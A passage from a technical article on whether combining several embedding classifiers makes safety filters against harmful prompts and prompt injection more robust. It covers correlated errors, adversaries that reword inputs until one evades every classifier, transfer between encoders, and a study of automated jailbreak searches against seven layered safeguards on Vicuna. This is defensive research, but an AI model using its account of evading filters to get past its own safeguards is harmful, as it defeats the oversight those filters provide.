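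A developer can recognise this cause by showing people the texts that the encoders all missed. If these readers disagree with the label or with one another, the text or the label is the likely problem, especially if classifiers built very differently also miss the text. It then helps to correct the label or supply the missing context, but not to add another encoder.

### Gaps in the labelled data

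Developers usually train all the heads on the same labelled texts, so the heads share any gaps in those texts. As a result, the heads can all miss the same text even when none of the encoders has a blind spot.

Suppose two encoders each represent whether a text is in Base64 as a direction in their embedding space, and the training texts don't vary along either direction. A logistic regression head trained on either encoder with a penalty on large weights will give that direction zero weight, because any other weight would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If an attack is written in Base64 and only this feature would reveal it, both heads will miss it.

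This is probably partly why the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 detector that Liu and colleagues tested on web agents missed malicious forum comments until they trained it on similar ones. Four more encoders with heads trained only on general prompt injections might well have missed the comments too.

Shared misses indicate a gap in the training set if the missed texts have a format or subject that is rare in it, and adding examples of that kind reduces the misses. Training each head on a different labelled set would make the gaps differ, but each head would then have fewer examples to learn from.

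### Shared ancestry

Encoders from different organisations often descend from the same pretrained model, and their embeddings can remain similar as a result. Different encoders' embeddings normally don't line up number by number, but *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that those of E5, GTE and Stella, which all have BERT as their backbone, did. Jha and colleagues embedded the same passages with each encoder, in batches of 8,192, and looked for the nearest vector from another encoder. Among these three, it belonged to the same passage at least 99% of the time. Between encoders with different backbones, it almost never did.

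The most likely explanation is that the three encoders started from the same or very similar weights, and that later training changed them too little to break the correspondence between their embedding coordinates. So they may have inherited the same weaknesses and the same tokenizer.

Evidence that related models make the same mistakes is mixed and comes mostly from generative language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models, a shared architecture raised that rate by 7.6 percentage points and a shared developer by 6.6, from a baseline of about 40%. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between related and unrelated models. When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same answers,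 Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The best evidence that mixing encoder families helps is the mental-health study by Boulila and colleagues, in which it helped more than combining retrained copies of one encoder. But mixing families doesn't make the encoders' errors independent.

Encoders with different base models can also have learned from the same web pages. If a slang term or a new kind of attack is missing from all their training text, none of them will represent it well. Two signs that encoders share a base model or training text are that they miss more texts together than unrelated encoders of equal accuracy, and that the texts they all miss contain words and strings that were rare when they were trained. To reduce the overlap, a developer can choose an encoder with a different base model and tokenizer, or one trained further on text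 from the filter's own field, as MentalBERT was.

Documentation helps with this choice but isn't always complete. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

### The same training goal

Nearly every encoder goes through contrastive training, so a distinction that this training rarely rewards will be weakly represented in all of them, whatever their base model. This probably explains why all 13 encoders in one study performed at chance on four-digit numbers, and why a change of topic nearly always affects an embedding more than a negation does.

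A weakness caused by a shared training goal appears even in encoders that differ in base model, tokenizer and training data, but it is weaker in a model trained for another purpose. A developer can therefore fine-tune one encoder on the filter's own labels, which gives it a different training goal, or use a probe on a language model's internal vectors, as Anthropic did.

If the developer can train an encoder, adding near-misses to its training pairs also helps counter this cause. But if every encoder is trained on the same near-misses, the encoders will still share any remaining gaps.

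### Do all good encoders converge?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed a more fundamental reason than shared origins for networks to become alike. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that the internal representations of modern neural networks are converging as the networks get larger, because they all learn the structure of the same world. The name refers to Plato's idea that appearances reflect a single underlying reality.

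Today's networks have similar architectures and training objectives and learn from much of the same data, so their embeddings might be similar even if they don't capture anything about the world. Two good encoders could still keep different information, because an embedding keeps only part of what a text contains.

The two explanations have different consequences for someone building a filter. If encoders are alike because of how people train them, training one differently will make its errors differ. But if they are alike because they are all approaching the best description of language, their errors will overlap more as they improve, and only a worse encoder or one with different information will make different errors.

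Jha and colleagues defend a stronger version of the hypothesis for text. They conjecture that networks with the same training goal converge so closely that a program can learn to translate between their embeddings without seeing any text embedded by both. Their program, vec2vec, receives one encoder's embeddings of a million passages and another encoder's embeddings of a million different ones. Small networks map both kinds into a shared space and out again, and training pushes them to meet these conditions:

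- A second network, trained to spot translations, can't tell them from the target encoder's real embeddings.
- An embedding that goes through the shared space and back into its own space, or is translated to the other space and back, returns to about where it started.
- Texts that were similar before translation are still similar afterwards.

This can work only if the two spaces have much the same shape. It is like fitting one unlabelled map over another by matching the coastlines.

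To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated the embedding of each text and checked whether the nearest real embedding, out of 8,192, belonged to the same text. The training passages came from a set of questions with Wikipedia answers. The last column is for medical records, which are quite unlike them:

| Translation | Backbones | Matched without translation | Matched by vec2vec | Medical records, vec2vec |
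|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | BERT, BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTE to E5 | BERT, BERT | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| Granite to GTR | RoBERTa, T5 | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | T5, BERT | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| CLIP to Granite | CLIP, RoBERTa | – | 72% | – |
| GTE to CLIP | BERT, CLIP | – | 0% | – |

The evidence for convergence comes mainly from the distant pairs, because the near pairs' embeddings already matched without translation. Granite and GTR, for example, have different backbones and tokenizers, yet on familiar text vec2vec found the right passage 99% of the time. However, training is unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

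The geometry that encoders share is less reliable on unfamiliar text. On medical records, vec2vec's translation from GTR to E5 found the right record only 1% of the time. Disguised attacks are at least as unlike Wikipedia as medical records are, so encoders may well agree less about them too. Embeddings from CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, were also harder to translate, and translation between CLIP and GTE failed completely. This is consistent with different kinds of training producing different geometries, although a limitation of vec2vec could also explain the failure.

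### Why similar geometry doesn't mean identical errors

A second encoder would be useless if the two had converged completely, so that one's embeddings were an exact rotation of the other's, with e′ = Re for every text. For any weight vector w on the original embeddings, the vector Rw has the same length and gives the same totals on the rotated embeddings, because Rw · Re = w · e. Two logistic regression heads trained on the same labels with the same penalty would then give every text the same score, and ρ would be 1.

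Real encoders are far from that. After translation from Granite to GTR, the average cosine with the true embedding was 0.80, but a simpler matching method that almost never found the right text still reached 0.70, because GTR places all texts near each other. If 0.70 is roughly the average for unrelated texts, the earlier correction for crowding turns 0.80 into (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.33.

A cosine of 0.33 is still enough to find the right passage. If the embeddings of unrelated texts pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the highest cosine among 8,191 wrong candidates would typically be only about 0.14. So vec2vec can match passages almost perfectly even when the two encoders represent much of what distinguishes one text from another differently.

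The matching test is also easier than a filter's task. Most of the passages cover different topics, so an encoder that represents topic well will pass. A latent blind spot concerns texts that differ by a "not" or a number. Two encoders can arrange topics the same way and still differ in how well they separate a sentence from its negation.

Even two encoders with unrelated geometry will miss the same text if its label is wrong or if both heads lack the right examples. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, distinguish representational similarity, which compares two models' internal representations, from functional similarity, which compares their outputs. A developer choosing encoders for a filter needs to know their functional similarity.

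If convergence causes joint misses, they should persist even when the developer varies the base model, the training goal and the labelled data, and they should make up a larger share of all misses as encoders improve. The best remedy would then be to add an ensemble member that uses information the text doesn't contain, such as who sent the message or the protected model's internal response to it.

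### Language models that make the same mistakes

The largest studies of shared errors concern language models that answer questions. Goel and colleagues start from a measure called error consistency. Let c_obs be the share of questions that two models either both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Then

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

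Two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. In the example with easy and hard texts, both classifiers are right on 86.8% of harmful texts and both are wrong on 6.8%, which adds up to 93.5% before rounding. This gives k = (0.935 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.64, which equals ρ, as it always does when the classifiers have the same miss rate.

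Goel and colleagues extend the measure to account for how much probability each model assigns to each wrong answer. By this measure, they find that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also find that when a weak model labelled training data for a stronger one, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had differed more.

Kim and colleagues report the same trend. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. According to their regression for the second leaderboard, the rate is about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

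Convergence might explain why more accurate models make more similar errors, and Kim and colleagues mention translation between embeddings as a hint of a possible mechanism. But more accurate models also make fewer errors, and these may be concentrated on questions with an incorrect answer key or one very tempting wrong option. Their errors would then look more alike even if the models had not become more similar internally.

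The same study found that when one language model judged other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. If developers use a language model to label texts, its labels could hide the misses that a filter's encoders share in the same way.

Manrique and colleagues report an even higher figure for their legal questions, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share of those models that chose the most popular wrong option, some of the agreement is automatic, because a question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

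A majority vote of all 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute this gap to correlated errors, but weak models are also part of the reason. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, so the vote still did much better than a typical model.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't support their conclusion that the models collectively know the answer. With four options per question, at least one of 15 programs guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

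The number of unanimous answers is better evidence that the questions vary in difficulty. If the models' errors had been independent, all 15 models would have been right on about three of the 305 questions and all wrong on practically none. Instead, they were all right on 95 and all wrong on five. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern.

Fortuna and Bertalanič could test that model more directly because their questions have numerical answers. Fifteen language models gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from a public set, and the researchers measured each error in powers of ten. When they averaged each model's errors on each question, the averages of two different models had a correlation of 0.827 across questions.

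A few questions with extreme answers inflate that figure. Measures less sensitive to extremes gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.67. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and after removing that shared tendency too, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.69.

However, once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on a question, its repeated answers to that question were practically independent. Nearly all the correlation came from differences between questions. That is why combining 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy did better, with an error 6.6% below that of teams made up of just one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič say their correlations don't identify the cause, which could be shared training text, the questions themselves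 or errors in the answer key.

These findings give some reason to expect encoders to make correlated errors too. Several recent encoders, such as gte-Qwen2 and e5-mistral-7b-instruct, are language models with further training, so they may inherit gaps that language models share. If encoders become more alike as they improve, replacing two old encoders with two new ones could lower each encoder's miss rate but make the second encoder a less useful addition to the first.

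But these figures don't carry over to a filter with two labels. Such a filter has only one wrong answer for each text, so two members that are both wrong always agree, and the 42%, 60% and 87% have no counterpart. A correlation between the sizes of numerical errors also isn't the same as ρ. For example, in the hidden-factor model of Turkmen and colleagues, two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful texts and have a hidden correlation of 0.6 miss only 3.9% in common.

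The language models also answered without a head trained on examples of the task. A trained head can recover distinctions that an embedding represents only weakly, but gaps in the labels can also add errors that both classifiers share. The errors of two embedding classifiers could therefore be more or less correlated than those of two language models.

A developer can measure how strongly the classifiers' errors are correlated. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Text filters fail far more often, so a test on labelled texts can reveal the correlation. If two classifiers each miss 10% of 1,000 correctly labelled harmful texts, they would both miss about 10 of the same texts if their errors were independent, but about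 68 if the correlation ρ were 0.64.

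## What changes when an adversary chooses the text

A miss rate is an average over a collection of texts, so it predicts how a filter will do on ordinary traffic only if that traffic resembles the collection. An adversary's texts aren't a representative sample, because the adversary can keep rewording a message until one version gets through. If one flag is enough to block a text, the adversary needs to find only one joint miss, a version that every model misses.

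### Expected tries

In the simplest model, each try is an independent random draw from the harmful texts. If the filter misses a share q of them, an adversary needs 1/q tries on average. These are the results for classifiers that each miss 10%, using the joint miss rates calculated earlier:

| Filter | Misses | Average tries | Success within 5 tries | Success within 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
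| One classifier | 10% | 10 | 41% | 99% |
| Two, ρ = 0.6 | 6.4% | 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Two, ρ = 0.3 | 3.7% | 27 | 17% | 85% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 100 | 5% | 39% |

A second encoder forces the adversary to make more tries, but a persistent adversary will eventually find a text that both classifiers miss, as long as such texts exist. How much the extra tries matter depends on the time and risk each one involves. If a service suspends an account after five flagged messages, the adversary gets a message through on 41% of accounts against one classifier and on 5% against two independent ones. If the adversary has a private copy of the filter, 100 tries may take only seconds.

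The model overstates the filter's protection because it assumes adversaries try texts at random, when real ones learn from each result which kinds of text the filter handles badly. In the earlier example with easy and hard texts, 10% of harmful texts were hard, and each classifier missed 82% of those. Against two such classifiers, an adversary trying harmful texts at random needs an average of 15 tries to succeed. One who has worked out which texts are hard and sends only those needs an average of 1.5. Against ten such classifiers, that adversary would need about seven.

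A filter that flags one version of a message will probably flag close rewordings too. Because these attempts are not independent, an adversary who learns nothing from failure may need more tries than the table suggests.

One safeguard that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested was a linear probe on a language model's internal vectors, which is much like a classifier head on an embedding. The probe caught 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. When an automated search that took the probe into account reworded the same requests, the probe caught none of the 300 resulting prompts. The search typically tried 720 candidates per request. At a miss rate of 11%, even that many random candidates would almost always include one that the probe missed, so the result doesn't show how much the direction of the search helped.

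### Transfer

An input made to mislead one model transfers if it also misleads another. Transfer matters most when the adversary can test texts on only one member of an ensemble, for instance because only one encoder is public.

Similar representations make transfer more likely. In the extreme case described earlier, one encoder's embeddings are an exact rotation of the other's, so every text that misleads one classifier also misleads the other. When the encoders are less similar, part of the effect carries over. Suppose two heads each give a harmful text a total of 2, and the filter flags anything above −1.1, which corresponds to a score of 0.25. A rewording that lowers the first head's total by 3.1 gets past the first classifier. If half of that drop carries over, the second head's total falls only to 0.45, so the second classifier still flags the text. The adversary would have to lower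 the first head's total by 6.2 to get past both classifiers this way.

If a change that misleads the first encoder has no effect on the second, the adversary needs another change that misleads the second without undoing the effect on the first. This is harder, but an adversary who can test texts on both encoders can search for one. Low transfer between encoders therefore protects a filter much better when one of them is secret.

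In a 2020 experiment by Jin and colleagues, texts designed to mislead one classifier appear to have misled two others only about 15% and 10% of the time. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives these transfer rates as 84.9% and 90.2%, but those percentages appear to be the other two classifiers' accuracy on the texts.

A high transfer rate can also mean that the second model does very little. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested prompts designed for one safeguard on the others. With the strongest safeguard left out, the prompts succeeded almost as often against the others (69.5%) as against the one they were designed for (71.7%). But the same prompts succeeded 73.5% of the time with no safeguard, and four of the seven safeguards let practically all of them through.

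### Weak defences against altered images

Researchers in image recognition had already asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) distinguished a static adversary, who doesn't know about the defence, from an adaptive one, who knows about it and plans around it. They tested three combinations of defences against an adaptive adversary.

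One combination, called feature squeezing, runs a classifier on an image and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colour levels and one smoothed. It flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Its designers had reported an accuracy of 99.74% against static adversaries. He and colleagues measured how much an adaptive adversary had to change an image to mislead the classifier, as the Euclidean distance between the old and new pixel values:

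| Defence | Handwritten digits | Small colour photos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |

The adversary succeeded on every image in these tests. Smoothing gave no protection, and reducing the colours forced the adversary to make larger changes, though they were still small. Combining the two defences was not much stronger than reducing the colours alone. Another combination used three detectors that different researchers had designed separately, and misleading all three took barely more distortion than misleading the strongest one. For several of the defences, images altered to mislead one could also mislead another, which He and colleagues suggest is one reason combining them helped so little.

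The result does not apply directly to text, because an adversary can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount but can only change text in whole characters or words. Three failed combinations also don't prove that every combination fails. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that weak defences can complement each other if they are numerous and diverse enough, although it concedes that sets of two or three rarely work against every kind of adversary.

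### Five detectors and a rephrasing step

Chai and colleagues built an ensemble to detect hate speech, rumours and extremist posts that people have altered to avoid detection. An altered post is useful to its author only if it keeps its meaning, so the system uses a language model to rephrase each incoming post several times, which tends to remove the wording that lets a post evade detection. Five fine-tuned models (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) score the original and every rephrasing, and the system averages the scores.

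The researchers used four existing programs that alter posts in different ways. These are the shares of altered posts that misled each detector on a set of tweets about news events, for whichever program did the most damage:

| Detector | Misled |
|---|---|
| BERT alone | 74.95% |
| BERT with rephrasing | 31.91% |
| Five models, using the least uncertain verdict | 24.43% |
| Five models with rephrasing | 19.68% |

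Under the simple model, an adversary would need about five altered posts to get one past the strongest system, compared with 1.3 for BERT alone. Adding four models to the rephrasing step gained 12 percentage points. That may understate the benefit of redundancy, because the rival method in the third row, which uses the same five models without rephrasing, did better than BERT with rephrasing.

In a second experiment, Chai and colleagues trained the models on posts altered by three of the programs and learned a weight for each score. New posts from those programs misled the full system 10.59% of the time and the best single-model version 13.56% of the time. For posts from the fourth program, which was not used in training, the rates were 13.16% and 23.05%, so the extra models helped more against unfamiliar alterations.

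These figures don't show how well the ensemble would perform against an adaptive adversary. The four programs are general-purpose and were not designed to defeat this system. The second experiment also appears to score every method on the same altered posts, which tests how well each handles alterations not aimed at it.

Chai and colleagues also offer a proof that more rephrasings help. If a detector's scores on n versions of a post have variance σ², and their expected value lies on the correct side of the threshold at a distance δ, then the chance of a correct verdict is at least

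1 − σ² / (nδ²)

With σ = δ and ten versions, this guarantees 90%. But the proof assumes that the errors are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.3, the guarantee for ten versions falls to 63%, and adding more versions cannot raise it above 70%. An adversary looks for posts on which the errors agree.

### Seven layered safeguards

The most detailed study of an adaptive adversary facing several safeguards at once is the one that Alotaibi and Ahmed published in August 2026. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open language model with weak safety training, and had a search program try to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The program knew which safeguard it faced. A language model then judged whether each answer was harmful. They repeated everything three times, and later ran a second program that works differently and tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts:

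| Safeguard | How it works | Harmful answers, first program | Second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that is improbable according to Vicuna | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks unusual tokens without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Linear classifier on Vicuna's internal vectors | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | The same, closer to the input | 75% | 21% |
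| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusals | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Separate language model fine-tuned to classify prompts and answers | 3% | 19% |

Only the guard model gave much protection against the first program, and it did far worse against the second, even though the second program tried far fewer prompts. A safeguard's measured strength therefore depends on which adversary tested it.

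Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "these safeguards fail together" can mean three things:

1. An adversary who writes a new prompt for each safeguard can get the same requests past both.
2. Both safeguards let the same prompt through.
3. An adversary who attacks the assembled stack gets a request past all of it.

Suppose an adversary can get the same 70 of 100 requests past either of two safeguards, but needs different prompts for each because each safeguard blocks every prompt designed for the other. The safeguards' failures then overlap completely when measured by request and not at all when measured by prompt. Neither measure shows how many of the 70 requests would get through if the adversary designed prompts to pass both safeguards at once. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 70. The joint-miss formula applies only to overlap measured by prompt.

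### The same requests

For the first measure, the researchers calculated how strongly each pair's failures correlated across the 100 requests. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which suggests that the models' weaknesses overlap considerably.

But they also ran the search several times with no safeguard. Any two of those runs succeeded on largely the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation than this baseline, none by more than 0.026. Because the baseline varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs, no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded it. When one of the researchers relabelled several hundred answers by hand, the baseline fell to 0.594 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it.

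The safeguards' failures are still highly correlated, at 0.585 on average, mostly because Vicuna answers some requests much more readily than others. When the researchers accounted for how often the unprotected model had answered each request, the average correlation fell by 71%, to 0.171. A statistical model in which the safeguards share only the difficulty of the requests predicts a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in software.

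Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a different cause. All the safeguards except the token-anomaly statistic and the guard model depend on the same protected model, so a prompt that pushes that model into unusual behaviour could defeat several at once. The study can't confirm or rule this out, because it never varies the protected model while keeping everything else the same.

### The same prompt and the whole stack

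For the second measure, every safeguard received the same 800 prompts, collected from all the searches. The correlations now ranged from 0.016 to 1.000. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe were perfectly correlated because neither blocked any prompts, so their results were identical to having no safeguard. Without that comparison, they would have seemed to share a blind spot.

For the third measure, the first program attacked several safeguards at once. Against all seven, it got harmful answers to 2.3% of requests, too few to compare with the 3% it got against the guard model alone. Without the guard model, it succeeded on 57.3%. The other six safeguards had all failed separately on 47.3% of requests, so that was the predicted rate for the combination. The best of the six alone let 64.7% through, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as predicted. The researchers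 also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between safeguards, but chance variation between searches may explain much of it. A request counts toward the prediction only if every separate search succeeded on it, and even two searches against an unprotected model don't always succeed on the same requests. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.620, both would succeed on about 67% of requests, 7 points below either one alone. That is about the gap they found for the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic, which blocked almost nothing and so had little opportunity to interact. With six separate searches, chance can lower the prediction further. Their practical advice to attack the whole stack still holds, since there is no other way to learn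 what an adversary can do to it.

The evidence for interaction is much stronger for false refusals. The assembled stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with the 60 expected from testing each safeguard separately. No safeguard had refused any of the additional 23 alone. No search was involved, and the result was the same in all three repetitions. This is probably because the refusal prompt and the perturbation aggregator change what the model receives, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone.

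A repeat with Llama 2, which has stronger safety training, was less informative. The program succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without safeguards, and the baseline correlation varied from 0.171 to 0.504. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but almost all of those would have failed anyway, so blocking them added little protection.

### What applies to embedding classifiers

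Most of the seven safeguards are not embedding classifiers, so the 0.620 and the other correlations can't be used to estimate ρ for two encoders. The two probes are the closest match, and they had the highest correlation, 0.646, but they use the same network and were trained on the same texts. Classifiers built on two separate encoders may well be less correlated.

The unexpected refusals shouldn't occur in an ensemble of embedding classifiers, because no member changes the text the others receive. The 60% prediction would have been correct for such an ensemble under the any-flag rule.

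The three measures apply here too. A developer who creates evasive texts for each encoder separately learns which messages an adversary can get past each one, but not whether a single text gets past both. Difficulty also matters, because if some messages are easy to disguise from any encoder, replacing one encoder with another won't help much.

The guard model's results show the risk of relying on one strong member in an ensemble. A developer who had tested only with the first program would have kept the guard model and perhaps dropped the rest. But against the second program, the guard model was no better than the perturbation aggregator and worse than the refusal prompt. Both programs used single prompts to attack seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for newer systems, longer conversations or prompt injection.

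## How to test whether another encoder helps

A test on a fixed set of labelled texts can show whether a second encoder catches anything the first one misses, though it can't predict what an adaptive adversary will find. The developer needs harmful and harmless texts that neither classifier's head was trained on, plus a separate validation set for choosing thresholds. The developer then runs both classifiers on the same test texts and records the pair of verdicts on each text, not just each classifier's total.

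### The error table

Suppose the test set has 1,000 texts that should be flagged. Each classifier misses 100 of them, and they have 37 of those misses in common:

| | Second catches | Second misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First catches | 837 | 63 | 900 |
| First misses | 63 | 37 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Written for counts, the formula for the error correlation gives

ρ = (837 × 37 − 63 × 63) / √(900 × 100 × 900 × 100) = 27,000 / 90,000 = 0.30

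The share of the first classifier's misses that the second catches, 63 out of 100, is easier to use than ρ. With only 100 misses, its 95% interval is roughly 53% to 72%. The interval for ρ is about 0.21 to 0.39.

A test with 100 harmful texts instead of 1,000 would be very imprecise. The first classifier would miss about ten, and if the second caught six of those, the confidence interval for the share it catches would run from 31% to 83%.

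Joint misses are rarer still. The 37 in the table are consistent with a true joint miss rate between 2.7% and 5.1%. If the two classifiers erred independently, there would be only about 10, which is consistent with a rate between 0.5% and 1.8%. When a test finds no joint misses in n harmful texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 harmful texts with no joint misses to show that a pair misses fewer than one in 1,000.

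All these intervals assume that the texts are independent. Fifty rewordings of one jailbreak template provide little more information than one of them, so a set of 1,000 texts built from 20 templates provides much less information than 1,000 independent texts would.

The harmless texts need a separate table. If two classifiers each flag 100 of 10,000 harmless texts, with 40 in common, the pair flags 160 under the any-flag rule, or 1.6%.

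### Can one number pick the encoder?

A developer with ten candidate encoders may want to rank them by ρ and build only the most promising pair. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested how well ρ and nine other diversity measures predict what an ensemble gains. Three of those nine also measure pairs. For the table above, the disagreement rate is 12.6%, double fault (the share of texts that both get wrong) is 3.7%, and Yule's Q is (837 × 37 − 63 × 63) / (837 × 37 + 63 × 63) = 0.77.

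The first experiments used simulated teams in which all members were equally accurate and all pairs were about equally dependent. Every measure's rank correlation with the majority vote's gain over the best member was between 0.94 and 0.99 in absolute value.

The relationship between diversity and accuracy weakened when diversity could vary between pairs of classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on 18 of 30 items, and for eight of the ten diversity measures, the rank correlation with the majority's accuracy fell to 0.52. In one of these teams, the majority was right on only 17 items, fewer than any member alone, even though the average ρ was a seemingly ideal −0.06.

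On real data, the relationship was weak. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers that used different measurements of breast tumours. The rank correlation between ρ and the majority vote's gain over the best member was −0.21, and the best measure reached 0.38. Double fault correlated in the wrong direction. Teams with more joint errors gained slightly more, perhaps because weak members leave more room for improvement. In a similar study, Shipp and Kuncheva found that double fault was one of only two measures that correlated reasonably well with majority voting. The two results are compatible if joint errors are related to a team's accuracy but not to its gain over its best member.

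Kuncheva and Whitaker still think diverse classifiers are the right goal, but they doubt that anyone knows how to measure diversity in a way that helps build better teams. The Complementarity Index of Boulila and colleagues later had the same problem. A developer with only a few candidates doesn't need to predict whether a combination will help. Under the any-flag rule, the pair's misses are the joint misses in the table. For an average, a vote or a joined embedding, the developer can run the combination on the test texts and count its errors.

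### Fair comparisons

If two classifiers flag a text whenever either one does, and their thresholds stay the same, they can't catch fewer harmful texts than the first classifier alone, so the 63 extra catches are weak evidence by themselves. For example, a service might handle a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If each classifier flags 1% of harmless messages and their false alarms are independent, adding the second encoder catches 63 more harmful messages a day but raises about 9,900 more false alarms.

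An error table can mislead when two detectors flag harmless texts at different rates. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) ran two detectors on a large collection of prompts. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts and caught only 8% of indirect prompt injections, the kind hidden in emails or web pages. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Deepset's detector would seem to complement ProtectAI's well in an error table, even though flagging 82.4% of all texts at random would also catch about 82.4% of ProtectAI's misses.

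The developer should therefore use the validation set to choose thresholds at which the pair and the single classifier flag the same share of harmless texts. In the bell-curve model used earlier, lowering the single classifier's threshold to match the pair's false alarms cuts its misses from 100 to 60. The pair misses 37, so 23 of its 63 extra catches remain after the adjustment. Suppose the pair catches 33 texts that the adjusted classifier misses, and the adjusted classifier catches 10 that the pair misses. The net gain is 33 − 10 = 23, with a standard error of about √(33 + 10) = 6.6 and a 95% interval of 10 to 36. That would be a real gain, though a test half the size could easily have failed to show it.

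Matching the false-positive rates also requires many harmless texts. A threshold that flags 10 of 1,000 harmless texts may have a true rate between 0.5% and 1.8%.

The lower threshold is one of several cheaper or simpler alternatives that a second encoder has to beat:

| Alternative | What it means if the pair does no better |
|---|---|
| The first classifier with a lower threshold | The pair only caught more because it flagged more |
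| Two heads on the first encoder | The gain came from a second head |
| One stronger encoder that uses as much compute as both | The money is better spent on quality |
| The first classifier with cleaned-up input | Disguised text was the problem |
| The first classifier plus one that counts words or characters | A second encoder is more than the job needs |

For the two-head comparison, the second head must be trained on a different sample of the labelled texts or be of a different type, because training penalized logistic regression twice on the same data gives the same head.

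Comparing a combination with a stronger encoder matters because the combination can perform worse, as happened in the search tests by Ben Ayad and colleagues. Cleaning up the text can be enough without adding another encoder, as it was for the Base64 prompts in the study by Ahmed and colleagues.

Classifiers that count words or characters recognise meaning poorly, but they fail in different ways from an encoder. One that counts three-letter sequences finds ten of them in "instructions", and the typo "instructoins" still contains the first six. Such a classifier takes almost no computing time.

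### A best detector that changes with the test

The result of such comparisons can depend on the test set. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several kinds of detector on 694 prompts and tried each on four test sets. One came from the same sources as the training prompts. Another combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. A third combined prompt injections with harmless prompts that deliberately use the vocabulary of attacks, and the last was a separate prompt-injection benchmark. The table gives each detector's macro-F1, followed in brackets by the share of attacks it caught with 1% false positives. All figures are averages over three random splits of the training sources:

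| Detector | Same sources | Harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes | Separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF), logistic regression | 0.60 (28%) | 0.50 (11%) | 0.81 (23%) | 0.67 (4%) |
| BGE embeddings, logistic regression | 0.83 (51%) | 0.72 (19%) | 0.61 (1%) | 0.72 (6%) |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.95 (55%) | 0.75 (44%) | 0.64 (11%) | 0.64 (10%) |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.93 (74%) | 0.75 (34%) | 0.73 (35%) | 0.64 (10%) |

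Counting words was the worst method on the first two test sets but had the best F1 on the third. With false positives limited to 1%, DeBERTa beat it on the third set too. A developer who had tested on only one of these sets, or with only one of the two measures, could have chosen any of the four methods.

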